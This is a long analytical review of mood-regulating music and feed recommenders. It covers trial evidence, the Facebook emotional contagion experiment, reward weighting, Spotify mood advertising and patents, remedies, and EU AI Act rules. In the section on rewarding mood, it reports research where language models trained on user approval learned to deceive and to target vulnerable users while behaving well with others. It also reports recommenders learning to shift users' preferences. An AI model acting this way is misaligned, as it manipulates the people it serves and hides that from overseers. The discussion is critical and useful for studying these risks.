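The trials closest to mood-based selection ended within an hour, but people use music services for years. A playlist that calms someone tonight may have no effect on how they feel the rest of the week. Over months, using such playlists might make people less able to calm down without them, or keep a sad listener dwelling on the same troubles. Researchers know much less about everyday use than about single sessions, and most of the evidence on everyday use concerns ordinary recommenders that don't take mood into account.

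### Whether the effects last

In the 21 studies that Jin reviewed, no researchers followed people for more than a short period after the music ended. In Cai and colleagues' five-day chatbot experiment, the share of people who felt good *before* a session fell from 74% on the first day to 66% on the last, so the improvement after each session doesn't seem to have carried over to the next day.

A short effect can still be worth having. Someone who wants to fall asleep tonight doesn't need the music to make next week better. An app that claims to treat anxiety needs a longer-lasting effect, since its users want to be less anxious when they aren't listening.

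The largest study in Jin's review is the closest to a long test in daily life. Xiaoyi Song, Jie Zheng and Jun He ran it for 12 weeks with 500 Chinese university students. The proceedings of a consumer electronics conference in Busan list it as a six-page paper on AI music therapy and students' mental health (IEEE, 2025). The software chose music and adjusted it between sessions, based on students' physiological signals and their interactions with the software. Stress fell 25% more than in a group whose programme wasn't personalized, and positive feelings rose 16% more. Heart rate measurements supported the result.

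These percentages don't show how large the benefit was. If stress fell by 4 points in the control group, a 25% greater reduction would be 5 points, just 1 point more. Jin also points out that the result can't be credited to personalization, because the programme had several components. If students listened for five hours a week because the music adapted to them, and the control group listened for four, the extra hour might explain the entire difference. To test selection alone, Song and colleagues would have had to give both groups the same features and the same amount of music, and vary only how the software chose it.

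The result doesn't show which component of the programme worked. That might not matter to a university that wants to help its students, as long as the programme as a whole worked, but it means a streaming service can't conclude from the result that it should monitor its listeners' hearts.

### Students who let the platform choose

For *Algorithmically curated music listening and academic stress recovery in university students*, Zheng, Wang and Liu (2026) surveyed 312 undergraduates at three Chinese universities twice, four weeks apart. At the start, 178 students said they mostly let a platform choose their music, 108 said they mostly chose it themselves, and 26 did both equally. The recommendations came from ordinary services such as NetEase Cloud Music, and the survey didn't cover mood detection.

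Four weeks later, students who let the platform choose had an average stress score of 16.91 on a scale from 0 to 40, and those who chose for themselves had 18.77, after adjustment for their earlier scores. The gap of 1.86 points is about a third of a standard deviation. Students who let the platform choose also reported slightly fewer negative feelings, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in positive feelings.

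The students had chosen their own listening habits, so the gap in stress may reflect the kind of person who is happy to let software choose. Both groups also already had these habits at the first survey, when their stress was about equal. If letting a platform choose steadily lowers stress, a gap should have existed by then. The habit may help only at certain times, such as before exams, or something else may have changed during those four weeks.

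The number of participants raises another doubt. Only 287 of the 312 students completed both surveys, but the comparison includes all 286 who had a clear habit. Unless the researchers filled in missing scores, both figures can be right only if 25 of the 26 students with mixed habits dropped out.

Among the students who let the platform choose, those who trusted the algorithm more were less stressed at the second survey. Stress scores were 2.14 points lower for each extra point on a five-point trust scale, after adjusting for earlier stress. Trust might help people relax when they listen, but people may also come to trust a platform because its music helps them. Interviews with 24 of the students support the second explanation, since the students described trust as something they had developed or lost through long experience with one platform.

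Zheng and colleagues report contradictory results for emotional autonomy, their term for a person's sense of control over their own emotional life. In a regression that held other factors constant, greater autonomy predicted higher stress among the 178 students (standardized coefficient 0.19). But in a simple correlation, apparently across all 312 students, those with greater autonomy tended to be less stressed later (r = −0.18).

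Both results could be true if students who let the platform choose were very different from the rest. Suppose the correlation among those 178 was also about 0.19, and that the two sets of students had similar averages and spreads. The correlation among the other 134 would then have to be about −0.67 for the overall figure to be −0.18. That would be stronger than the 0.61 correlation between students' stress scores four weeks apart. The other factors in the regression don't explain the reversal either, because autonomy was almost unrelated to them.

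The printed regression also contains an error. Its result for earlier stress implies that the model explained at least 27% of the variation in later stress, but the paper gives 24.5%. The survey is therefore poor evidence on whether people who value control over their feelings do better or worse with a recommender.

One interview gives a more believable example of the problem. A student knew that the intense music she wanted when anxious didn't calm her. The app sometimes offered calmer music, and she saw the point of it, but she usually skipped it. Like the nurse with her bleak album, she wanted to hear music that didn't match how she wanted to feel, and she hadn't given the app a rule for which wish to follow.

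### Relying on a recommender

Relying on a recommender, like relying on morning coffee, can be harmless. This reliance would be a problem if people could no longer calm down without the recommender, or if they forgot how to choose music for themselves.

Zheng and colleagues' interviews show why some students don't choose their own music. One couldn't be bothered to pick music before exams and was content with whatever came on in the background. Another said of her platform, "I actually trust it more than I trust myself sometimes", because it had played songs that helped her in a bad mood and that she wouldn't have chosen. She may have learned from those songs what works for her, or stopped trying to find out. Each student gave only one interview, so the interviews can't show whether the students had become better or worse at choosing music.

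Other students gave up the recommendations easily. One grew tired of popular songs that didn't suit him when he was anxious, and stopped using the daily list. Another repeatedly deleted and reinstalled his app to erase what it had learned, because he found its suggestions "uncomfortably accurate". Neither seems to have depended on the software, though people who leave a service are the least likely to depend on it.

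Listeners may find it harder to notice a gradual loss of variety in the music they play. Zheng and colleagues cite research on Spotify by Anderson and others, which showed that recommendation can reduce this variety. A listener with fewer kinds of music to draw on might have fewer ways to change a mood, although the same ten songs can work very well for calming down.

Heavy use is weak evidence of dependence, because distress can also lead people to listen more. In *Music Listening in Times of COVID-19 Outbreak*, a Brazilian survey, 87% of participants said they engaged more with music during social distancing. People with severe symptoms of depression were more likely than people without depression to use music to relieve bad moods, for example "to ward off stressful thoughts". If a service found that its heaviest users were also its saddest, it couldn't tell from this alone whether the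 music had made them sad.

### Sad music and rumination

Sad listeners often choose sad music, and *Extreme Metal Music and Anger Processing* summarizes studies that found both good and bad effects. People aged 15 to 25 used music to immerse themselves in sadness, which helped them process it and feel better. A study of 65 adults from five countries had similar results. In other research, people felt more depressed after listening to sad music, possibly because they used it to ruminate.

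People with depression may be at more risk. *Group Rumination* (Garrido, Eerola and McFerran, 2017) surveyed people recruited through online depression groups and mental health websites about their listening habits. Those with depression were more likely to use music for what the researchers call group rumination, or dwelling on their troubles together. The survey can't show whether this habit deepens depression or whether depressed people are simply drawn to it. Still, a service has reason to be cautious about connecting sad listeners with one another, for example by showing them each other's comments.

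People with depression also report benefits. *Help! I need some music!* examined posts in a Reddit forum about depression, and many of them described music as healing, or as a way to cope or relax. The researchers compared the posts with the Healthy-Unhealthy Music Scale, a questionnaire that separates helpful uses of music from harmful ones and includes feeling happier after listening as a healthy item. People who recommend music on a forum are probably those it has helped, so the posts don't show how common the benefit is.

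A questionnaire of this kind asks what listeners do with music and how they feel afterwards. A service can't get this information from the titles they play. The same ballad might help one person cry and then ring a friend, while another plays it repeatedly and goes to bed feeling worse. An app that responds to a request for sadder music would get more information by asking how the listener felt an hour later and again the next morning.

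Much of the favourable evidence comes from people who chose the sad music themselves. They may have known what they needed, or stopped when it no longer helped. A system that detects sadness and plays sad songs removes that choice, so these studies don't show that its listeners would also benefit.

### The Facebook experiment

The best-known attempt to change feelings through a recommender was an experiment on 689,003 users of Facebook's News Feed, which shows people their friends' posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published it in 2014. *Emotional Contagion*, part of sociologist Matthew Salganik's social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes how the researchers randomly hid some posts with positive words from one group and some posts with negative words from another, and compared each with a control group.

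People who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words and more negative ones in their own posts, while people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. These changes were tiny. With four groups of about 172,000 people each, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of just 0.01 standard deviations, so a statistically significant result could still be far too small to notice. The experiment also measured words rather than feelings, and someone whose friends sound gloomy may write less cheerfully out of politeness.

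*Digital emotional regulation paradox* calls online emotional contagion robust and cites later studies that found it on other platforms. A robust effect can still be small, and the Facebook result gives little support to the fear that a company can make its users miserable by reordering posts.

The study found a small effect but set off a large dispute over consent. The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Critics objected that this wasn't real consent to an experiment and that the study lacked a meaningful independent ethical review. The journal later printed an editorial note about the questions people had raised over consent and the opportunity to opt out.

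Kramer defended the research in a public post quoted in The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014). He said the team cared about Facebook's emotional impact and wanted to investigate a common worry, that seeing friends' happy posts makes people feel negative or left out. That was a good question, and the average harm was probably slight. But the users were in the same position as Tom, whose speaker played him cheerful songs without telling him why. They had no way of knowing that someone had selected the posts they saw to test their emotions. With so many participants, some were probably going through a very bad week, and the researchers hadn't given them a chance to decline.

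Some researchers responded by changing their methods. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, cited ethical concerns about manipulating what people see and instead observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week. Observation avoids imposing a mood on anyone, but it makes causes harder to establish because people choose whom to follow. Researchers can also experiment with consenting volunteers, as later studies of browsing and social media have done.

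### Browsing and mood

In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, Kelly and Sharot (2024) asked volunteers to browse the web and submit their histories, then scored the words on each page as positive or negative. One study included 287 people who browsed for 20 minutes a day over five days, and another included 447 people who browsed for half an hour. In both, people who read pages with more negative wording tended to have slightly worse mental health, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.14. The negativity of the pages predicted less than 2% of the variation in mental health.

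To test cause and effect, Kelly and Sharot had 102 people read two webpages that were either negative or neutral. Those who read the negative pages reported a worse mood. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, and the people who had read negative pages chose pages with an average negativity score about 30% higher than the others did (0.034 against 0.026). Bad moods led people to negative material, which can in turn worsen mood.

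Kelly and Sharot suggest that recommendation algorithms might strengthen this loop, because many learn from users' past behavior. A music service that matches sad listeners with sad songs could do the same, although their experiments used text and lasted only minutes. The loop may also fade within hours, and they didn't follow anyone for longer than five days.

They also tested a remedy, a label beside each search result that indicated whether the page generally made people feel better or worse. People who saw the labels chose fewer negative pages than people who didn't, though the difference was only just significant. In a further study of 200 people, mood was better after pages with more positive labels, but everyone saw the labels, so the study can't show that the labels improved mood.

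This remedy would suit people who think the user must set the goal, because it informs readers and leaves the choice to them. Kelly and Sharot recommend showing the labels only alongside information on how useful each page is for deciding what to do and how much it adds to a person's knowledge, because a page about smoking and cancer may make someone feel worse but save their life. A music app could similarly mark songs that usually leave listeners calmer, and a grieving listener could ignore the marks.

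### Feeds that researchers re-ranked

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the longest experiments on changing what people see in their feeds. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 American volunteers used a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly gave each person the ordinary feed or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from reliable sources.

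The gap between how warmly people rated their own political party and the opposing one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Well-being didn't change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent about 20 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 20 more on X.

The lack of any effect on well-being is only weak evidence against mood-regulating recommenders. Stray and colleagues wanted to reduce political hostility, not improve mood. The extension worked in desktop browsers, so it didn't change the feeds on people's phones. The well-being result also combines all five alternatives, which could hide a benefit from one of them.

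The length of the experiment is useful for judging other studies. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that people take about three months to adjust to a platform change. A four-week study of a music app might therefore reflect users' response to its novelty, and even a 12-week study would end just as their habits were settling.

Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users felt angry or sad when they viewed political tweets the platform had recommended. Another study surveyed people repeatedly during their ordinary use of Twitter and linked that use to lower short-term well-being. Neither study changed what people saw, so these feelings may have had other causes.

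A laboratory experiment came closer to adjusting emotion directly. *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025) describes software that edits the emotional impact of pictures. Participants browsed a simulated feed of real Instagram posts for five minutes, and after 30 seconds they could switch from the edited feed to a second one. As the title reports, the editing changed what people felt and when they left. The researchers wanted to help people spend less time browsing, whereas a company that earns more when people browse longer would want the opposite.

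### Whether any system used the person's current mood

None of the experiments on browsing and social media selected items using an estimate of how the person felt at the time. The table shows the basis for selection in these experiments and in the music studies.

| Study | Length | What the selection depended on | Used current mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer, Guillory and Hancock | One week | Positive or negative words in posts | No |
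| Kelly and Sharot, labels | One session | The reader's choice, guided by fixed labels | No |
| *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* | Five minutes | A level of editing set by the researchers | No |
| Stray and colleagues | Six months | Political tone, quality or news content | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Four weeks | The platforms' usual recommendations | Not examined |
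| Song and colleagues | 12 weeks | Interaction records and physiological signals | Possibly |

Song and colleagues' system is the most likely exception, because physiological signals can give clues to a person's state. But Jin lists the system's rules for adjusting the music as unspecified, so other researchers can't tell whether it estimated mood or just learned which songs each student played to the end.

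Two smaller studies in Jin's review used brain signals to guide music for people with symptoms of depression over days or weeks. In a Spanish pilot, ten people with an average age of 84 heard pieces they had chosen, while software adjusted the loudness and tempo according to brain signals that the researchers associated with arousal and valence. Four people withdrew for health reasons. Depression scores improved by an average of 17% in the six who completed ten sessions over five weeks, but the pilot had no control group or follow-up. In the other study, 16 Chinese students with mild symptoms heard music guided by their brain signals for ten minutes a day over 14 days. Their depression scores fell, but the eight students in the control group heard no music, so any pleasant music might have had the same effect.

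### Long use, stopping and mood disorders

No study reviewed here followed people who used a mood-regulating recommender for many months. A system might help at first and then lose its effect as people tire of the songs, or become more useful as it learns their tastes. Average results could also hide people who get worse. If a recommender slightly calmed 95 of every 100 people and drew the other five into rumination, the group would still look better off on average.

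People with mood disorders have the most to gain and perhaps the most to lose, but there is little evidence about them. The interviews about MoodDJ excluded people with a current mental-health diagnosis, and most participants in Jin's review weren't patients. Researchers can include such people safely enough to learn something. In *Psychophysiological effects of music on sadness*, for example, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied responses to music in participants with and without depressive symptoms. Longer studies would need a plan for anyone whose symptoms worsened, since a depressed person may keep using an app that isn't helping.

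None of these studies measured what happens when people stop, either, though that would be the most direct test of dependence. Researchers could recruit volunteers who had used a mood-regulating recommender for six months and switch it off for a randomly chosen fortnight. If the volunteers slept and felt about as well as before while picking their own music, there would be much less reason to worry about dependence. A few bad nights followed by a return to normal would suggest an ordinary habit. If they were still struggling at the end of the fortnight, the researchers would need to know how they had coped before they used the app, because some may have started using it when they were already sleeping badly.

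## Who sets the target mood, and what the service gains

A streaming company could test whether listeners depend on its recommender by switching it off for a fortnight, but it would lose listening time and perhaps some subscribers. The listener's benefit and the company's profit often coincide. When they don't, which one the recommendations serve depends largely on the number that engineers built the system to maximise, called its objective or reward.

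### The price of a point of mood

Suppose a listener marks her mood as low, and the system predicts how she will respond to two playlists.

| | Playlist A | Playlist B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in mood, in points | 2 | 0.5 |
| Listening time, in minutes | 20 | 60 |
| Her rating, out of five stars | 3 | 4 |

When a listener feels low, a system that maximises ratings or listening time may play her old favourites that she enjoys for an hour but that leave her almost as low as before. A system that maximises mood would choose a different playlist, one that improves her mood more.

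An engineer who wants both minutes and mood can add them together, using a weight *w* for the number of minutes that one point of mood is worth:

score = minutes + *w* × rise in mood

A scores 20 + 2*w* and B scores 60 + 0.5*w*. A scores higher only if 1.5*w* is more than 40, so *w* has to be more than about 27 minutes per point. A company that set *w* at 20 could honestly say that its system took mood into account, but the system would still play B, which would score 70 to A's 60.

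The listener can't see *w*. If she asks for something calm, the system can use *w* to choose among calm playlists.

Listening for a long time isn't bad in itself, and the listener might think the time well spent. But people also leave music on because nothing prompts them to stop. In an interview with KQED, the journalist Liz Pelly distinguishes music people like from music they seem "statistically likely to not hit skip on".

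Spotify earns very little from one free user's evening. It made €482 million from advertising in the third quarter of 2026 and had 499 million free users, according to *Spotify's direct ad sales drop €53m as biddable channels drive 9% growth* (Rijo, 2026). That is about €0.97 per free user for the quarter. If free users listen for two hours a day, Spotify's stated average for all users, an hour brings in about half a cent, and B's extra 40 minutes bring in roughly a third of a cent. But if every free user listened for 40 extra minutes once, and advertising grew in proportion, Spotify would earn about €1.7 million more. A company can drift towards B even if no employee wants to keep sad people listening.

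### Rewarding mood instead of minutes

A company could drop minutes from the score and reward the system only for the moods that listeners report. This would be an improvement in the example, but it also has faults.

Measuring mood right after a song favours songs that lift it only briefly. Suppose one song raises mood by 3 points for ten minutes and another raises it by 1 point for three hours. If the app asks listeners to rate their mood as soon as the music stops, the first song scores three times as high, although the second provides six times as much improvement when points are multiplied by minutes. Asking three hours later would help, but by then the listener's mood may depend on a phone call or supper, and fewer people will answer.

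A system that controls the timing of the questions can also raise its score without playing better music. If people typically rate their mood at 4 as they leave work and at 6 after supper, a system that asks at those two moments records a gain of 2 points whatever it plays. This can also happen by accident, since people who open a mood app when they feel unusually low will often feel better later anyway. An app that follows the iso principle can raise its score by taking its first reading after the gloomy opening songs, which may have lowered the user's mood. The recorded gain would then include any recovery from that drop.

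Finally, a company can raise the score by favoring listeners whose moods improve easily. Suppose one listener gains 2 points per session, and Ines, who has been low for weeks, gains 0.2. If each has 50 sessions, the average gain is 1.1 points. If the app sends reminders to the first listener and neglects Ines, so that the first has 90 sessions and Ines has 10, the average rises by 65% to 1.82. No session has become more helpful, and Ines gets less help than before.

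Experiments with chatbots suggest that models can learn to find such weaknesses during training. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and to behave properly with everyone else. A music recommender has fewer means of persuasion than a chatbot, and real people may respond differently from simulated ones. But a reported mood is also a form of user feedback, so a recommender could learn to exploit it in a similar way.

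### Changing the listener

A system that is rewarded over months can also gain by changing what the listener wants. Suppose Tom listens for 30 minutes each evening to music he loves. If the system plays bland background music instead, he gives up after 20 minutes for the first ten evenings, then gets used to it and leaves it on for 45. Over 30 evenings, the music he loves yields 900 minutes and the bland music yields 1,100. A system that maximizes only tonight's minutes will keep playing what he loves, but one that maximizes the month's total will play the bland music and change his habits.

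*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the general theory. Engineers usually treat a person's wishes as fixed, but here the person's judgement of each recommendation depends on a "cognitive state", *θ*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. In simplified form, a recommender that maximises long-run engagement maximises the sum over time of *R*(*θₜ*, *aₜ*), the reward for its action at time *t* given the person's state at that time. Because its actions also affect *θ*, the system can increase the total by moving the person into a state that produces higher rewards.

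In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one, which turns him into a believer, and gains 100 for each one after that. Its total returns to zero at the second step and becomes positive at the third. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple case with two possible states, where the change from one to the other can't be reversed. If the change allows a higher average reward than the system could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

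Planning less far ahead would protect Tom, but it wouldn't prevent some harmful choices that bring an immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click today and loses users' trust later, so a system with a short planning horizon keeps choosing it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The equivalent in music might be a song that lifts people's moods tonight but that they are sick of within a week.

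The harder problem is deciding whose judgement should count when a person changes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find faults in all of them. The nurse who set a rule for her bad evenings shows what several of them would mean:

- If only her original wishes count, the system may hold her to her Sunday rule for years after she has stopped wanting it.
- If only her final wishes count, the system can do as it likes with her as long as she ends up approving.
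- If the system may act only when every version of her would prefer this to having no system, it is unlikely to harm her but may never play a note.

A ban on all influence wouldn't suit a mood-regulating recommender, because its users want it to change their mood. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about therapy chatbots.

### Simulations and real services

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had already tested the idea on simulated users, whose preferences drifted towards whatever was convenient given the items they expected to see. They trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement, another to maximise long-run engagement, and a third to maximise long-run engagement with a penalty for moving users' preferences away from two baselines: the preferences they started with and those they would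 have developed if they had seen random items.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but its choices scored slightly below zero when judged by users' original preferences. The penalty largely fixed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

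These results show that a recommender can learn to change people, but they don't show that music services do this. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the long-run system would act on its incentive, and they acknowledge that real users may behave differently. The 2024 paper is theoretical, and Williams and Carroll used simulated users.

Companies train recommenders for long-run reward, and Carroll and colleagues cite work led by YouTube and Meta with significant gains in performance. The incentive therefore exists outside the laboratory, but in 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice. Facebook's News Feed experiment doesn't provide that measurement, because researchers chose how to filter the posts, rather than an algorithm learning to alter people's moods because doing so increased its reward.

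### Advertising by mood

Spotify's use of mood in advertising is much better documented, because the company promotes it. Spotify's *Programmatic Advertising*, a page for advertisers, lists music categories including "Happy", "Moody", "Romance" and "Sleep". Advertisers bid in an automated auction to reach people who are currently playing music in these categories. According to Spotify's *Targeting on Ad Studio*, the company identifies playlists that fit an activity, moment or mood, then plays the advertisement to people listening to them. When Spotify introduced playlist targeting, it told brands that people who press play often signal "a common activity or mood", according to Research Live's *Spotify launches playlist targeting service*.

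Spotify doesn't need to know how anyone feels to sell ads based on mood playlists. Someone playing a "Moody" playlist may be cheerful, but the advertiser only needs the playlist's listeners, as a group, to differ a little from other listeners. In a more recent guide, Spotify tells advertisers that a cooking playlist on a Friday evening signals "wind-down mode and receptivity". This is the kind of targeting that worries critics of mood advertising, where a company sells access to people when they are easiest to persuade.

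Spotify defends the practice on privacy grounds, saying that it matches advertisements to what people are streaming at the time, using its own data, and doesn't need to track them across other websites. That is a fair defence of advertising based only on the current playlist, but in the same guide Spotify invites advertisers to combine the playlist with what it knows about its audience. According to the programmatic page, they can also bring in data from other companies and match it to a listener's device.

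Mood data has also gone to outside firms. In a press release, the advertising group WPP (2016) announced that its agencies would get "first-mover access to Spotify's mood data" and could connect it with their own data to target consumers. AdExchanger reported that the data were anonymised and aggregated. Agencies would define groups of consumers and send them to Spotify, which would return them with information about the groups' listening. WPP called the agreement "multi-year" but gave no end date, so the release is evidence of a deal in 2016, not of current practice.

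If advertisers bid for listeners by mood, a streaming service could have a reason to change those moods. For example, if they paid 20% more for "Happy" listeners than for "Moody" ones, the service would earn more by moving people from the "Moody" playlist to the "Happy" one. Spotify's advertising pages and the WPP announcement contain no evidence that Spotify chooses music for this reason. It has a more ordinary interest in keeping people on particular playlists, because its Sponsored Playlists, relaunched in 2026, let one brand buy all the advertising on a playlist such as RapCaviar or Today's Top Hits. Listeners may hear fewer advertisements in return, which can benefit them too.

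### Patents and a sales pitch

The best-known document about Spotify and emotion is a patent for software that the company says it has never built. Spotify applied for the patent, *Identification of taste attributes from an audio signal* (Hulaud, 2021), in February 2018 and received it in January 2021. The software would process a user's voice and background noise to recommend content. According to patent passages quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify's latest invention monitors your speech, determines your emotional state*, intonation, stress and rhythm could be used to classify the speaker as "happy, angry, afraid, sad or neutral", and background sounds such as traffic or other people talking could indicate the setting. The patent's main argument for this approach is that people find it tedious to answer questions about their tastes, but people who think the user must name the mood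 consider those questions the main safeguard.

The digital rights group Access Now asked Spotify to abandon the technology, arguing in *Dear Spotify* (2021) that monitoring people's emotions would give the company dangerous power over them. In its reply of 15 April, Spotify (2021) wrote that it "has never implemented the technology described in the patent" and had "no plans to do so", adding that companies patent inventions for many reasons besides wanting to use them. A coalition including more than 180 musicians and human rights organisations then asked for a public promise never to use, license, sell or monetise the technology. According to Access Now, Spotify didn't answer by the coalition's deadline of 18 May. The reply is good evidence about Spotify's products in 2021, but it leaves the company free to change its plans.

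Companies continue to patent such ideas. *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (MediaPost, July 2026) describes a device from Meta, Facebook's parent company, that would record speech and analyse the speaker's tone, pace, pauses and breathing. The prediction that this could affect advertising is MediaPost's, and the patent doesn't show that Meta sells or uses such a device.

A sales pitch is also weak evidence, because the seller may exaggerate. In 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* obtained a confidential 23-page Facebook document about young users, which sales staff were apparently using to pitch to one of Australia's four largest banks, according to The Conversation. IBTimes UK's *Facebook targeting 'insecure' children and young people, leaked secret document reveals* says the document described monitoring posts and pictures in real time to determine when people as young as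 14 felt "stressed", "defeated" or "anxious". The document also mentioned "moments when young people need a confidence boost".

Mumbrella's *Facebook rejects claims it targets 'insecure' teens* reports that Facebook admitted the document existed but disputed the interpretation. In Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, the company said it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said a researcher had analysed anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that Facebook had shared the results with an advertiser but nobody had used the analysis to target advertisements. Facebook also conceded that the research had skipped its usual review process. The public record doesn't establish that any teenager saw an advertisement because they felt insecure.

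### Cheaper background music

Pelly's book *Mood Machine* (2025) describes another way a service can profit from mood playlists, which is to pay less for the music on them. She told KQED that Spotify's research in 2012 identified a "lean back listener", who picks a mood or activity and lets the music run. By 2017, she says, the company had begun a programme called Perfect Fit Content. Production companies supplied stock music under invented artists' names for playlists such as ambient piano, and Spotify paid lower royalties for these tracks and gave them priority. By 2023, hundreds of playlists consisted almost entirely of such tracks. Pelly criticised a model in which "the imperative is simply to keep listeners around" in a Harper's Magazine passage quoted in Elezea's *The Ghosts in the Machine* (2025).

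According to MIDiA Research's *Background music is a short-term win for DSPs*, Spotify responded that its editors focus on music that "positively resonates with our users" and that background listening has stayed low for a decade. The company has also denied creating fake artists. In furia's *You choose the mood you seek* (2025), a former Spotify employee of ten years confirms part of Pelly's account, describing "secret preferential treatment" of background music with lower royalties. His confirmation is useful because he is otherwise critical of her book, which he calls journalism "to explicate a grudge". He says Pelly never interviewed him, although he offered to talk to her several times.

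None of this shows that listeners felt worse. An anonymous piano piece may calm a tired person as well as a famous one, and the musicians have a clearer complaint than the listeners. But the company now has a reason to consider cost as well as mood. It gains by playing the cheaper of two equally calming pieces, and it may gain even when the cheaper one is slightly less calming.

The former employee was more worried about numerical targets. He says staff often lacked the information to judge how machine learning was affecting the music. He also says that simple systems he made in a few hours always chose better than the elaborate ones he compared them with. He was judging his own work, but he shares a common complaint about targets of any kind, that people stop checking whether a higher number means a better result.

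### Remedies

The table shows how four possible remedies would affect the choice between playlists A and B.

| Remedy | Effect on the choice | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Listener sets the mood and a time limit | B no longer benefits from its extra 40 minutes | The company may give her target little weight |
| Subscriptions replace advertising | Extra minutes bring in no advertising money | Long listening may keep people subscribed |
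| Mood data stay out of advertising | None | The company still wants minutes |
| Outsiders audit the system | They can find out what *w* is | The company may not act on the findings |

The easiest remedy is to ask the listener to set the target, which Spotify's Prompted Playlist already lets paying users do. The listener also needs to set a time limit. If the nurse asks to be calm within twenty minutes and for the music then to stop, the service can't sacrifice her calm to keep her listening for another forty minutes. The engineers also no longer need to decide how much her mood matters relative to listening time, because the system can find the most calming music that fits the time she has chosen.

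Subscriptions remove the direct link between time spent on the service and advertising income, but Pelly points out that Spotify also uses recommendations to retain subscribers. A subscription could worsen the conflict of interest in one respect, because someone who learns to calm down without the app may cancel, and the company profits if she keeps needing it. A subscription service also saves money by playing cheaper music. People who can't or won't pay would keep the ad-funded version, which has the strongest conflict of interest, unless the company changed that version too.

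Keeping mood data away from advertisers would prevent a company from selling access to people when they feel worst. To work, the rule would have to cover more than reported moods. If the nurse plays something called "Songs for a Bad Night", the title reveals roughly what she would have marked on the grid. Spotify would therefore have to stop selling categories such as "Moody" and perhaps "Sleep", although it could keep "Cooking" and "Workout". The promise Access Now's coalition requested is a good model because it ruled out licensing and selling as well as use.

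All three remedies depend on companies doing what they say, and listeners can't check whether they do. An auditor with access to the system could read its objective, see whether the target mood had drifted, and compare next-day moods between people who received the recommendations and a random group who didn't. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method might also help. It estimates before release how a new recommender would shift people's preferences, but so far they have tested it only on simulated users.

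Auditors would have to look well beyond the average listener. If a system mistreats 2% of its users, as in Williams and Carroll's experiment, an auditor who examines 50 accounts at random has a 36% chance of finding none of them. It takes 149 accounts to reduce that chance below 5%, and the auditor still has to recognise the mistreatment in the records. Auditors also need to be free to publish what they find. An audit puts little pressure on a company that can choose its own auditor or end the audit when it likes.

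## What the law forbids, requires and leaves open

The most detailed rules on inferring people's feelings are in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others. Its rules on emotion recognition depend on which signal a service uses to estimate mood, not on how the music affects the listener.

### Emotion recognition starts with the body

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list faces, fingerprints, voice, gait, keystrokes, click patterns, heartbeats and EEG. The Act's definition of biometric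 data is wider than the one in EU data protection law because the data don't have to identify anyone.

The Commission also reads "emotion" broadly. A company can't avoid the rules by claiming to detect an angry "attitude" instead of anger. The Commission excludes pain and fatigue because they are physical states. Software that counts a newsreader's smiles is emotion recognition only if it uses them to infer an emotion such as happiness.

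One of the Commission's examples is close to a mood-regulating recommender. A smartwatch measures the wearer's voice or heart rate, estimates whether they are sad, happy or bored, and suggests ways to feel better. The Commission classifies it as high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the results.

A system that never names an emotion is harder to classify. Suppose an app learns which tracks slow a listener's pulse and plays them whenever the pulse is fast. Its maker could argue that it detects only a physical state. But if the maker advertises the app for relieving tension, a regulator could reply that it uses a fast pulse as a sign of tension. None of the Commission's examples settles the question.

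### What applies in December 2026

The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later amended part of the timetable because technical standards and national arrangements for checking high-risk systems were late. It postponed the main duties for high-risk uses such as emotion recognition to 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, which is a delay of 16 months. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. They also added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026, but these concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

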